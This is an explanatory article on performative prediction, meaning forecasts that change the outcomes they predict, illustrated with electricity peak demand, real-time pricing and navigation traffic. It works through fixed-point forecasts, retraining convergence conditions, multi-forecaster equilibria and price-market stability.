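# Forecasts that change the outcomes they predict in energy and traffic systems

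## How a forecast changes the thing it forecasts

In performative prediction, publishing or using a forecast changes which outcomes are possible or how likely each one is. Forecasts of electricity demand, electricity prices and travel times are often performative, because the people and machines that receive them can act before the hour being forecast.

In Ontario, Canada, forecasting a peak in electricity demand can lower or prevent it. The grid company, the Independent Electricity System Operator (IESO), publishes a web page, the *Peak Tracker*, that forecasts demand for the next 24 hours and notes whether it could bring one of the year's ten highest peaks. Under the scheme set out in IESO's *Industrial Conservation Initiative* (2020), large factories pay towards building and maintaining the power system in proportion to their share of demand in the year's five highest hours. A plant that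 idles its machines in those hours lowers its bill for the following year, so factories cut their use when IESO forecasts a peak. During a hot week in September 2017, demand still reached 21,786 megawatts (MW), and IESO's *Increasing consumer participation helping meet peak demand* (2017) put the cut by participating customers at over 1,500 MW. That figure reflects both the charge, which gives customers a reason to cut their use, and the forecast, which helps them decide when.

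A forecast changes the outcome it predicts in four steps. Someone issues the forecast, an audience receives it, the audience acts differently because of it, and those actions together produce a different outcome from the one that would have followed without the forecast.

| Step | Peak demand | Day-ahead power trading | Car navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The grid operator publishes the expected peak and its hour | Operators and private forecasters predict tomorrow's demand | An app predicts the travel time on each route |
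| Audience | Factories that pay peak-based charges | Companies that buy and sell power | Drivers |
| Reaction | They cut or shift their use | They change their bids | They switch to the route with the shortest predicted time |
| Outcome | Demand in the forecast hour | The price, and the demand of customers who pay it | The travel time on each route |

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a traffic example. A crowd leaves a concert, an accident partly blocks the main road, and the navigation system predicts that a small country road will be faster. Enough drivers follow the prediction to jam the country road, so it is no longer faster.

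A forecast creates a feedback loop only if someone or something receives it and reacts in a way that affects the outcome. A forecast of the return of Halley's comet has a large audience, but nothing the audience does can change the orbit. The sociologist Robert Merton used this example in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) to mark the limit of such loops, which he thought occurred only in human affairs. Grunberg recounts in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) that the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum disagreed, citing automatic fire control, the machinery that aims a gun, which obeys only natural laws. The dispute matters in practice for power systems, where a home battery programmed to charge in the hour with the lowest forecast price completes the loop without anyone making a decision that day.

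### Electricity terms, and the difference between a forecast and a price

Load is the power that customers draw from the grid at a given moment, in megawatts or gigawatts (1 GW is 1,000 MW). A customer's coincident peak is its load at the moment when total load is highest, and Ontario bases its charge on it. Generation has to match load continuously, and the system operator, called the transmission system operator in Europe, is the company responsible for this. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) explains that each European operator forecasts the next day's load for its bidding zone, the area within which power trades at a single price, and publishes the forecast alongside the load it later measures.

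Much of the trading takes place before anyone uses the power. In the day-ahead market, generators offer and suppliers bid for each hour of the following day, and an auction sets the hourly prices. Actual use and production rarely match these trades exactly. A company's imbalance is the difference between what it traded in advance and what its customers used or its power stations produced. The operator offsets the total imbalance at short notice by paying some plants or users to raise or lower their output or consumption. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026), a study of French national load, notes that suppliers care mainly about day-ahead forecasts, which directly influence market prices, while the operator needs forecasts from a few minutes to a few hours ahead for balancing.

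A posted price is a price fixed and announced before consumers decide how much to use. A price of 30 cents per kilowatt-hour states the terms of sale, so it cannot turn out wrong the way a forecast of 50 GW can. But the seller sets the price from predicted demand, and buyers read a high price as a sign of scarcity and use less. The demand forecast behind the price can therefore fail for the same reason as in Ontario, because customers respond to a number that someone computed beforehand. A seller who raises the price for an evening hour usually wants demand to fall, but when a forecaster's warning makes demand fall, the forecast is, by the ordinary measure, an error.

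### The linear model

The simplest description of the loop is a straight line. Let f be the published forecast and y the outcome:

y = a + b f

The number b is the response slope, the amount by which the outcome moves when the forecast rises by one unit. If b is positive, the forecast is self-fulfilling and moves the outcome towards itself. If b is negative, the forecast is self-defeating and moves the outcome away. If b is zero, nobody reacts, and forecasting is the ordinary problem of estimating a.

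Suppose that the peak is 50 GW if the operator forecasts 45 GW, and that it falls by 0.5 GW for each gigawatt forecast above 45. Then the peak is a + b × forecast, with a = 72.5 and b = −0.5. (The 72.5 is the line's value at a forecast of zero and has no physical meaning.) If the operator knows that customers would use 50 GW if no forecast alarmed them, and publishes 50, the peak is 72.5 − 25 = 47.5 GW, so the forecast is 2.5 GW too high. An analyst who looks only at the record will conclude that the operator overestimates demand, although customers would have used 50 GW without the alarm.

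Publishing 47.5 instead does not help, since the factories then cut less and the peak comes to 48.75. There is nevertheless a number that works. Setting y equal to f and solving gives the fixed-point forecast, the one that is correct once people have reacted to it:

f* = a / (1 − b) = 72.5 / 1.5 = 48.33 GW

Forecasts in this system are self-defeating, meaning that a higher forecast always leads to a lower peak. An accurate forecast still exists, because a forecast of 48.33 GW leads to a peak of 48.33 GW.

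A little algebra shows how far any other forecast will miss:

f − y = (1 − b)(f − f*)

A forecaster's mistakes look larger than they are in a self-defeating loop and smaller in a self-fulfilling one. With b = −0.5, the visible error is one and a half times the forecast's distance from the fixed point. With b = 0.9, it is a tenth of that distance, so a forecaster who is 10 GW away from the fixed point sees an error of only 1 GW and may think the forecast is nearly right. Using cases from medicine and job training, Zezulka and Genin argue in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* that a self-defeating prediction alerts modellers that something has gone wrong, while they may take the success of a self-fulfilling one as evidence that events could not have gone otherwise. When b = 1, the formula for f* does not apply, and every forecast is correct if a = 0 but none is otherwise.

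### From Morgenstern's objection to an existence proof

Economists recognised this problem long before statistical learning systems existed. In *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting", 1928), Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasts were impossible. According to the summary in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that altered the outcome, and so would invalidate itself. Twenty years later, Merton named the opposite case the "self-fulfilling prophecy". In his parable, a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money from a sound bank, and the withdrawals make it insolvent. Merton discussed the self-defeating kind, which he called the "suicidal prophecy", in a footnote.

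The reply to Morgenstern came in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered a commodity whose suppliers plan according to a published price forecast, and Herbert Simon considered voters who read election forecasts and join the leader or rally to the underdog. All three asked whether a public prediction can change events and still come true. The outcome can be written as y = R(f), where f is the forecast, R is any response function, linear or not, and both y and f are measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The outcome cannot be below the forecast when f = 0 or above it when f = 1. If R is continuous, so that small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome, the two must therefore be equal for at least one value of f, and that forecast is correct.

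This argument requires the peak to change continuously with the forecast. Suppose the factories ignore every forecast below 49 GW and together shed 5 GW once it reaches 49. Any forecast below 49 then produces a peak of 50, and any forecast of 49 or more produces a peak of 45, so no forecast comes true. Software with a fixed trigger can behave this way. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that even then, if the forecaster may randomise and outcomes stay within known bounds, an efficient procedure can find calibrated forecasts. Calibrated here means that the average outcome matches the average forecast in every group of cases that a chosen set of tests can pick out. With n observations, the remaining gap shrinks roughly as one over the square root of n. In the factory example, the operator could each day publish 48.99 GW with probability 0.8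 and 49 GW with probability 0.2. The average peak would be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 45 = 49 GW, which matches the forecasts under any test too coarse to separate 48.99 from 49. Yet the forecast would miss by about 1 GW on most days and by 4 GW on the rest, so this kind of calibration may be of little use to someone deciding how many power stations to start.

Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that this requires knowing the whole response function, including how far people believe the forecast, and that the correct prediction changes with the degree of belief. In the peak example, if the true slope is −0.3 but the operator assumes −0.5, the operator publishes 48.33 GW and the peak is 49.0 GW. The correct forecast would have been 48.85 GW. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023)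 finds that a forecaster who minimises squared error and knows the reaction exactly should correct for it in full, which makes the forecast unbiased. When the forecaster is uncertain about the reaction, the best forecast is generally biased. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

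A response-aware forecast includes the expected reaction to it. Grid operators differ in how much of that reaction they try to include. IESO wrote in 2020 that its Ontario demand forecast leaves out the effect of the factories' scheme. For the Texas grid, Butler's *Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* presents a statistical model of how far large flexible users cut back. The model uses records from January 2023 to May 2025 and treats the months with peak-based charges separately.

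### Stable and optimal models

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon considered a forecast that was a single public number. A machine-learning model makes many predictions, one for each hour, household or road, and its owners regularly refit it to new data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to such models and gave it its name. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes an utterance that performs an act by being spoken, such as "I apologize".

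The framework starts from the distribution map, written D(θ). Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and D(θ) is the distribution of the data that arises while that model is in use. Each data point z consists of inputs, such as temperature and time of day, and an outcome, such as load. The basic version has no memory, so the same model always produces the same distribution; drivers who gradually lose faith in an app would violate that assumption. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) gives the penalty for the model's error on one data point, for instance the squared error. The performative risk is the average loss of a model on the data that its own use produces:

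PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice, once in the predictions and once in the data, and this gives two different meanings to "the best model". A model θ_S is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces:

θ_S minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ_S)

Retraining, which means fitting the forecast again to the outcomes that the last forecast helped to cause, leaves such a model unchanged. (Whether repeated retraining ever arrives at one depends on how strongly the data react.) A model θ_O is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all models, each judged on the data that its own use produces:

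θ_O minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ)

In the linear peak example, with squared error and random weather effects that the forecast does not alter, both definitions give 48.33 GW. They differ when the forecast also changes how predictable the outcome is. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. A feature X equals +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, so ε corresponds to the response slope. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), the same fixed-point formula as before, while the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

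When μ = 0.2, ε = 0.25 and X = +1, the stable model predicts heads with a probability of 77 percent, and heads comes up 77 percent of the time. The optimal model predicts 90 percent, and heads comes up 80 percent of the time. Its prediction is off by ten points, but its average squared error is lower, 0.170 against 0.179, because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin's outcome more certain and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering the loss in this way steering, as distinct from learning.

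Stability is also easier to check than optimality. To test for stability, an operator collects data while the model is running, fits a new model and sees whether it beats the old one. To test for optimality, the operator would have to know what the data would look like under models that nobody has deployed. A stable model can therefore pass every check its owner is able to run and still be a poor choice. Perdomo proved that a forecast can be calibrated against every bounded test and still have a performative risk at least as high as that of any alternative in the comparison. In the case b = 1, for example, an event happens with whatever probability the forecaster announces. Forecasts of 50 percent and 100 percent are then both correct, but only the 100 percent forecast makes the outcome certain.

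## When repeated forecasting settles and when it oscillates

An operator who does not know the response slope can look for the fixed-point forecast by publishing a forecast, measuring the outcome and publishing that outcome as the next forecast. This is the simplest form of retraining. In the earlier peak-demand example, where the slope is −0.5, the first four forecasts are 50, 47.5, 48.75 and 48.13 GW, and they converge to 48.33 GW.

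Now suppose customers react more strongly. The peak is still 50 GW when the forecast is 45 GW, but it falls by 1.2 GW for each gigawatt forecast above that, so a = 104 and b = −1.2. An accurate forecast still exists, at 104 / 2.2 = 47.27 GW. But if the operator starts at 50 GW and keeps publishing the latest peak as the next forecast, each forecast is further from 47.27 GW than the one before.

| Round | Slope −0.5, publish the latest peak | Slope −1.2, publish the latest peak | Slope −1.2, publish the average of all past peaks |
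|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 44 | 44 |
| 3 | 48.75 | 51.2 | 47.6 |
| 4 | 48.13 | 42.56 | 47.36 |
| 5 | 48.44 | 52.93 | 47.31 |
| Fixed point | 48.33 | 47.27 | 47.27 |

When the operator publishes the latest peak, the distance from the fixed point is multiplied by b in every round:

next f − f* = b (f − f*)

The forecasts therefore settle if the slope b lies between −1 and 1. They alternate above and below the fixed point if the slope is negative and approach it from one side if the slope is positive. With a slope of 0.9, they take 22 rounds to cut their distance from the fixed point to a tenth of its initial value, which means 22 years for a forecast of the annual peak.

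On a real grid, the swings cannot grow forever. If customers never use more than 50 GW, whatever the forecast, a forecast of 44 GW leads to a peak of 50 GW, and a forecast of 50 GW leads to a peak of 44 GW. The operator is wrong by 6 GW every time. Electricity prices that follow the last period's demand can swing in the same way.

As the last column of the table shows, the overshooting dies out if the operator publishes the average of all past peaks, because each new peak then moves the forecast less than the one before. In the linear model this works for any slope below 1, however negative. It fails for slopes above 1, because the outcome then rises by more than the forecast does, and both keep moving in the same direction without settling.

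### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result for models with many parameters. Their theorem uses three numbers.

The first, ε, measures how strongly the data react to the model. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and φ,

W₁(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε ‖θ − φ‖

Here W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, W₁ is the least work (mass times distance) needed to turn one pile into the other. In the peak example, raising the forecast by 1 GW shifts every possible peak by 0.5 GW, so ε = 0.5. In the linear model, ε is the absolute value of the response slope.

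The other two numbers, β and γ, describe the loss function. Its gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the parameters change. The loss is β-smooth if moving a data point or the parameters by one unit changes the gradient by at most β. It is γ-strongly convex if it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ everywhere, so the gradient at a distance r from the minimum is at least γr.

Let G(θ) be the model that fits best to the data produced by θ. The theorem states that

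‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖

If ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one performatively stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the current model's distance from it by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short proof:

1. The models θ and φ produce data distributions that differ by at most ε‖θ − φ‖.
2. By smoothness, switching from one distribution to the other changes the average gradient at any given parameters by at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.
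3. At G(φ), the average gradient on φ's data is zero, because G(φ) is the best fit to those data. On θ's data, the gradient at the same point is therefore at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.
4. By strong convexity, that gradient is also at least γ‖G(φ) − G(θ)‖. Putting the two bounds together and dividing by γ gives the inequality.

By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a rule that brings any two points closer by a fixed ratio has a single fixed point, and applying the rule repeatedly leads to that point.

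For a single forecast f with squared error (y − f)², the gradient is 2(f − y). Its size changes by 2 when either y or f moves by one unit, so β = γ = 2 and the threshold γ/β is 1. The theorem therefore gives the same condition as the calculation by hand, that the slope must lie between −1 and 1. A slope of −1.2 is beyond this threshold, and repeated forecasting does not settle there.

Because ε measures only the size of the reaction, the theorem treats slopes of −1.2 and +1.2 alike, although averaging stabilizes only the first. The theorem is also cautious because ε reflects the steepest reaction anywhere. Retraining may still settle when ε is above the threshold if the steepest reactions occur far from the forecasts the operator publishes.

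Strong convexity matters more here than in ordinary statistics, where fitting a convex loss without it is usually just slower. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equal to εθ. The loss is linear in θ, so the best fit always lies at one end of the range. Retraining therefore jumps between 1 and −1 for ever, however small ε is, unless it starts exactly at 0.

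Common forecasting models can fail this condition. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that squared error is not strongly convex at every data point once the model has inputs. For example, if a model multiplies temperature by a coefficient, a day at zero degrees gives no information about the coefficient. Adding a penalty for large parameters restores the condition but introduces some bias into the forecast.

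The theorem also assumes that the forecaster sees the whole distribution of outcomes. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues guarantee only that retraining gets close to the stable model, and only if ε is below γ/(2β), half the earlier threshold. The number of observations their guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of quantities measured in each one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that releasing a new version after every observation works well when reactions to the forecast are weak, but that retraining converges faster with more data collected between releases when reactions are strong.

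### When the stable model is a poor one

Retraining leads at best to a stable model, which may not be the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between them:

‖θ_O − θ_S‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a data point moves. The bound is small when people hardly react or when the loss is sharply curved, but it can be too loose to be useful. In the biased-coin example, the stable model has θ = 0.267 and the optimal one has θ = 0.4, a gap of 0.133. The bound allows a gap of up to 0.5, so it doesn't rule out any θ between 0 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the model would predict heads with a probability greater than 1.

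A stable model can even be the worst one available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. In a simple version, the outcome is z = 0.75θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the loss is

½(θ − z)² − ½z²

The forecaster's loss rises with its errors and falls as outcomes move away from zero. Each time the forecaster retrains, the data are already fixed, so only the error term depends on θ, and the best fit is θ = z. Starting from 1, the model moves to 0.75, then 0.56, and eventually to 0. Each refit lowers the loss on the old data but raises the loss on the data the model goes on to produce, from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08 and finally to 0, the highest value possible.

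In this example ε is 0.75 and the retraining threshold is 1, so the convergence theorem applies. Miller and colleagues proved that the performative risk is convex when ε is below half that threshold, γ/(2β), and a further condition on the data holds. A forecaster can then find the optimal model by moving steadily towards lower risk. Above γ/(2β), this method fails in some cases, including this one.

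The problem is much easier when the outcome changes linearly with the forecast and the loss is squared error, because the performative risk is then convex whatever the slope. In the peak example, the risk equals (a − (1 − b)f)² plus a constant for the weather, so it is lowest at the fixed point, even when b = −1.2.

For cases like this, Miller and colleagues propose first estimating the reaction to the forecast, then using that estimate to compute the best model. Without weather noise, the first two rounds in the table are enough to do this. A forecast of 50 GW gave a peak of 44 GW, and a forecast of 44 GW gave a peak of 51.2 GW, so the slope is −1.2 and the accurate forecast is 47.27 GW. An operator who instead republishes the latest peak as the next forecast moves further from that value.

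### Environments with memory

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop the assumption that the environment has no memory and let each distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the current model. They use a single ε to limit both influences, and retraining converges if

ε (1 + β/γ) < 1

For squared error, the threshold below which repeated forecasts settle falls from 1 to 1/2 when the outcome also depends on the previous outcome. In one example, the new outcome is 1 + ε × (last outcome) + ε × (current forecast), and the forecaster always publishes the last outcome. With ε = 0.6, forecasts that start at 1 rise to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and keep growing. Without the ε × (last outcome) term, they would settle at 2.5.

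Memory can also help forecasts settle, because the carry-over from one day's peak to the next partly offsets customers' reaction to the forecast. Take a linear grid in which the new peak equals a constant, plus 0.5 times the last peak, minus 1.2 times the forecast. If the operator publishes the last peak as the forecast each day, the deviation from the fixed point is multiplied by 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, and the forecasts settle. Without memory the factor would be −1.2, and the forecasts would oscillate more widely each day.

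Another way to handle memory is to retrain a model only after the outcomes stop changing. Brown and colleagues proved that this also converges when reactions are weak enough, though it takes more rounds. In simulations of loan applicants, in which three groups reacted at different speeds, waiting reduced the number of retrainings when reactions were weaker, but it never reduced the total time. Waiting would be a mistake in the grid just described. If the operator holds the forecast fixed, the effect of a 1 GW change in the forecast grows each day until it reaches 1.2 / 0.5 = 2.4 GW, so retraining on the settled peaks diverges.

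*Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (He, Bolognani and colleagues, 2025) models the memory explicitly. Each person's state, such as an opinion or a preference, depends on its own past value and on the current decision. The paper's algorithm changes the decision both to fit the latest data and to account for how the decision will shift the population in the long run. Ordinary retraining does only the first, so it aims at a stable decision, while this algorithm aims at an optimal one. The average squared gradient of the algorithm's long-run objective shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds. A gradient near zero means that small changes to the decision no longer help, although a very different decision might still be better.

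The result requires a population that settles down if the decision stays fixed, and a decision-maker who knows or can learn how the settled state responds to the decision. He and colleagues also assume that individuals do not affect one another. This seriously limits the result's use for traffic, where each driver's travel time depends on how many others take the same road.

### Several forecasters at once

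When several navigation apps predict travel times for the same roads, or several companies forecast the same hour's power price, each trains on data that the others' forecasts have helped to shape. In a performatively stable equilibrium, every forecaster's model is the best fit to the data that results when all the models are in use. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022) extends the convergence theorem to this setting. If a combined measure of the reactions to the forecasts, relative to the curvature of the losses, is below 1, there is exactly one such equilibrium, and repeatedly retraining all the models at the same time converges to it.

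Forecasters who would each settle alone can destabilise one another. Suppose two companies forecast the same peak, each with a response slope of −0.7. If one retrains while the other keeps its forecast fixed, the distance from the fixed point is multiplied by −0.7 each round and the forecasts settle. If both publish the latest peak as their next forecast, the slopes add up to −1.4 and the forecasts swing further from the fixed point each round. With an accurate forecast of 48 GW and a common start at 50 GW, the forecasts run 50, 45.2, 51.92 and 42.51 GW. Neither company would find the problem by testing its own model while the other's forecast stayed fixed. The total response matters more than the number of forecasters, since two companies that split the same customers may produce no larger a response than one.

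To use the 2022 theorem, a forecaster has to know how the loss gradient reacts to shifts in the data, and that is hard to establish when the distribution map is unknown. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, measure the effect directly. For each player i they define a sensitivity s_i, the largest change in the player's average gradient per unit change in everyone's decisions. Retraining converges if

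α > √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_n²)

where α measures how strongly the players' losses, taken together, pull them towards a single answer. In the example of the two companies, α is 2 and the right-hand side is 2.8. The ratio is 1.4, exactly the factor by which the swings grow.

The players can estimate the sensitivities from the gradients they observe while retraining. If the condition fails, the algorithm adjusts the loss functions to raise α. In tests on competing prediction platforms, crude-oil producers and ride-hailing firms, the algorithm reached lower losses than the five methods Zhong and colleagues compared it with, and reached them faster.

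"Arbitrary" in their title means that the players need not know the form of the distribution map. The data must still respond gradually to the decisions, because a jump after a tiny change would make s_i infinite. Also, a forecast that is stable under the adjusted loss may not be the one with the smallest error.

### Accurate forecasts and sudden reactions

Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani's argument that an accurate forecast exists works only if the response to the forecast is continuous, but the response can be strong. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note, the argument is a case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of many numbers, such as the load in each of 24 hours.

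Perdomo and colleagues proved a counterpart for fitted models. If the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters stay within a closed, bounded set, a stable model exists for any finite ε. This does not guarantee that retraining will converge to it. For example, the grid with a slope of −1.2 has an accurate forecast, but retraining on the latest peak moves away from it. There may also be several accurate forecasts, as in Merton's bank, where depositors can turn out to be right whether they expect solvency or failure.

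In the earlier example of factories that together shed 5 GW once the forecast reaches 49, no single forecast is accurate, and an operator who publishes the latest peak as the next forecast alternates between 50 and 45. If the operator instead publishes the average of all past peaks, the forecasts run 50, 45, 47.5, 48.33, 48.75, 49 and eventually converge on 49. The peak itself never settles and is 50 GW on about four days in five and 45 GW on the rest.

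Farina and Perdomo show that this kind of averaging works very generally. Regret is the total loss of the models a procedure has used minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight on the same data. A no-regret procedure has an average regret per round that falls towards zero. If a forecaster picks at random from all the models such a procedure has used, the resulting mixture is performatively stable up to the average regret. This means that no single model would have had an average loss lower than the mixture's by more than the average regret on the data the mixture produces.

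The theorem requires a bounded loss and a low-regret procedure, which standard methods provide for squared error. It holds for any distribution map, even when reactions to the forecast are strong or sudden. Farina and Perdomo extend the result to several forecasters, such as competing navigation apps, and to data that depend on the whole history of models.

Mixing models also avoids a computational obstacle. Anagnostides and colleagues had shown that when ε exceeds γ/β, finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard, which puts it among problems with no known efficient general method.

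The mixture is stable only in the sense that the forecaster has no reason to retrain. In the factory example, the load still jumps by 5 GW, and the grid operator still has to keep power stations ready for it.

Perdomo's efficient procedure for finding calibrated forecasts also mixes models. It can use an algorithm called K29. For each number it might publish today, K29 adds up the past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving most weight to days with similar conditions and forecasts close to that number. It then looks for a number at which these errors cancel out. If forecasts near the maximum were too low overall on comparable days, it publishes the maximum, and if forecasts near the minimum were too high, it publishes the minimum. After n days, the forecaster has n forecasting rules and picks one at random for each new prediction.

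"Efficient" here means that the data and computing time grow at a manageable rate, though the amounts can still be large. With ten tests of calibration, 10,000 observations and 95 percent confidence, Perdomo's bound allows an average error of about 12 percent of the full range of outcomes. Actual errors may be much smaller than this worst case. Collecting 10,000 observations of a daily peak takes 27 years. The proof also assumes that people react to a given forecast in the same way throughout, and that the forecast does not alter the model's inputs.

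Perdomo proves by example that calibrated forecasts can be as bad as any alternative. In the example, an event has probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who chooses at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is calibrated under any test that cannot distinguish the two numbers. Yet the average squared error is 0.25, the highest that any forecast can have in this system. Announcing 0 or 1 reduces the error to 0.01, because the event then almost never or almost always happens.

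The forecasts of 0 and 1 are equally good by squared error. If the event is a power cut, the forecast of 0 is better for the public, but a forecaster paid only for accuracy would have no reason to prefer it. Perdomo notes that the loss can instead reward a particular outcome, so someone has to decide what the forecast should achieve.

### What to check in a power or road network

Before relying on retraining to settle, an operator can check three assumptions behind the basic theorem.

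| Assumption | How a power network may break it | How a road network may break it | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth response: a small change in the forecast causes a small change in the outcome | Batteries and chargers all start in the hour with the lowest forecast price, so a tiny change in the ranking of hours moves the whole load | An app sends every driver to the route with the shortest predicted time, so a difference of a few seconds moves the whole flow | Does load or traffic jump when the forecast crosses some value? |
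| No memory: the same forecast always has the same effect | A battery that charged yesterday is still full, and a factory that stopped its machines has orders to catch up on | A queue from the last hour is still on the road, and drivers whom the app misled last week now ignore it | Does repeating a forecast the next day, in similar conditions, give the same result? |
| One forecaster: nobody else's forecast moves the outcome | The grid operator, suppliers and private forecasters all predict the same hour | Several apps route drivers over the same roads | What is the combined response slope when all of them update together? |

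## Electricity prices and the demand that answers them

Households on a real-time electricity tariff react to demand forecasts indirectly, through the price. If the grid operator expects high demand, it schedules more expensive power stations, the price rises, and customers use less than the operator expected. The response slope therefore depends on how much the price rises with predicted demand and how much customers cut their use when the price rises.

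### A price set from predicted demand

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, modelled a market that passes the wholesale price straight on to consumers. The same steps repeat in every pricing interval, which lasts five minutes in most regions of the United States:

1. The operator predicts demand for the coming interval. In the simplest version it expects demand to stay the same as in the last interval. Some popular forecasting methods at the time were variations on this rule.
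2. The operator uses the generators' offers to find the cheapest way to produce that amount, and sets the price at the cost of the last megawatt.
3. Consumers see the price and decide how much to use.
4. Reserve power stations cover any gap between predicted and actual demand, and the actual demand becomes the next prediction.

The operator knows how generators respond to the price, because they submit offers. It does not know how consumers respond, because they submit nothing.

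Suppose that consumers use 1,000 − 4p MW when the price is p dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh), and that the price is 0.1 times predicted demand. The next price is then

0.1 × (1,000 − 4p) = 100 − 0.4p

and prices settle at 100 / 1.4 = $71.43, where consumers use 714 MW. If consumers react three times as strongly and use 1,000 − 12p MW, the next price is 100 − 1.2p. A price of $45.45 would then balance predicted and actual demand, but the market moves away from it.

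| Interval | Price if demand is 1,000 − 4p | Demand (MW) | Price if demand is 1,000 − 12p | Demand (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | 800 | $50.00 | 400 |
| 2 | $80.00 | 680 | $40.00 | 520 |
| 3 | $68.00 | 728 | $52.00 | 376 |
| 4 | $72.80 | 709 | $37.60 | 549 |
| 5 | $70.88 | 716 | $54.88 | 341 |
| Balance | $71.43 | 714 | $45.45 | 455 |

The swings in the second market grow until the price alternates between $0 and $100, and demand between 1,000 MW and zero. The response slopes of the two markets are −0.4 and −1.2, so they follow the same pattern as repeated forecasts of a peak. Swings can grow even when consumers are not very responsive. With the original demand of 1,000 − 4p and a price of 0.3 times predicted demand, the response slope is also −1.2. Supply curves tend to be steepest when nearly every power station is running, so a market that is stable on most days could become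 unstable when power is scarce.

### The stability condition

Let D(p) be demand at price p, and S(p) the amount that generators are willing to supply at that price. The operator chooses the next price so that supply matches the last demand:

S(next p) = D(p)

Supply and demand are equal at the balancing price p*. If the price is slightly off, demand changes by D′(p*) megawatts per dollar of deviation, and the next price must move by 1/S′(p*) dollars per megawatt of that change. Each interval therefore multiplies the deviation by D′(p*) / S′(p*), which is −4/10 in the first market.

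Economists usually measure responsiveness by elasticity, the percentage change in quantity when the price rises by 1 percent. Since supply and demand are equal at p*, the ratio of the slopes is also the ratio of the elasticities:

next deviation = (elasticity of demand / elasticity of supply) × deviation

Small deviations die out if demand is less elastic than supply. For deviations of any size, Roozbehani and colleagues use θ*, the largest absolute value of the ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity at any price. If θ* is below 1, each change in the logarithm of scheduled supply is at most θ* times as large as the previous one, and the market settles from any starting point.

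A market can also settle when θ* is above 1. Prices settle in the table's first market even though θ* is infinite. Demand there falls to zero at $250, so its elasticity grows without limit as the price approaches that level. To cover such cases, Roozbehani and colleagues replace elasticity with a more general measure, the slope multiplied by (price/quantity)^l. Setting l = 1 gives ordinary elasticity, and l = 0 gives the plain slope. The market is stable if the ratio stays below 1 at every price for at least one value of l. In the table's first market, the ratio is 0.4 at every price when l = 0.

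A stable market can still be volatile, because weather and habits keep disturbing demand. Roozbehani and colleagues proved that the average relative change in supply from one interval to the next is at most C / (1 − θ*), where C depends only on the size of the disturbances. Raising θ* from 0.4 to 0.9 multiplies this limit by six.

A better forecast helps less than the linear model suggests. In the table's second market, predicting demand from the average of the last two intervals is enough to make small swings die out. Roozbehani and colleagues tested forecasts that combine several past demands in markets with curved supply and demand. When θ* was above 1.05, none of these forecasts stabilised the market from every starting point. When the price started close to the balancing price, some stabilised the market for θ* up to about 3.

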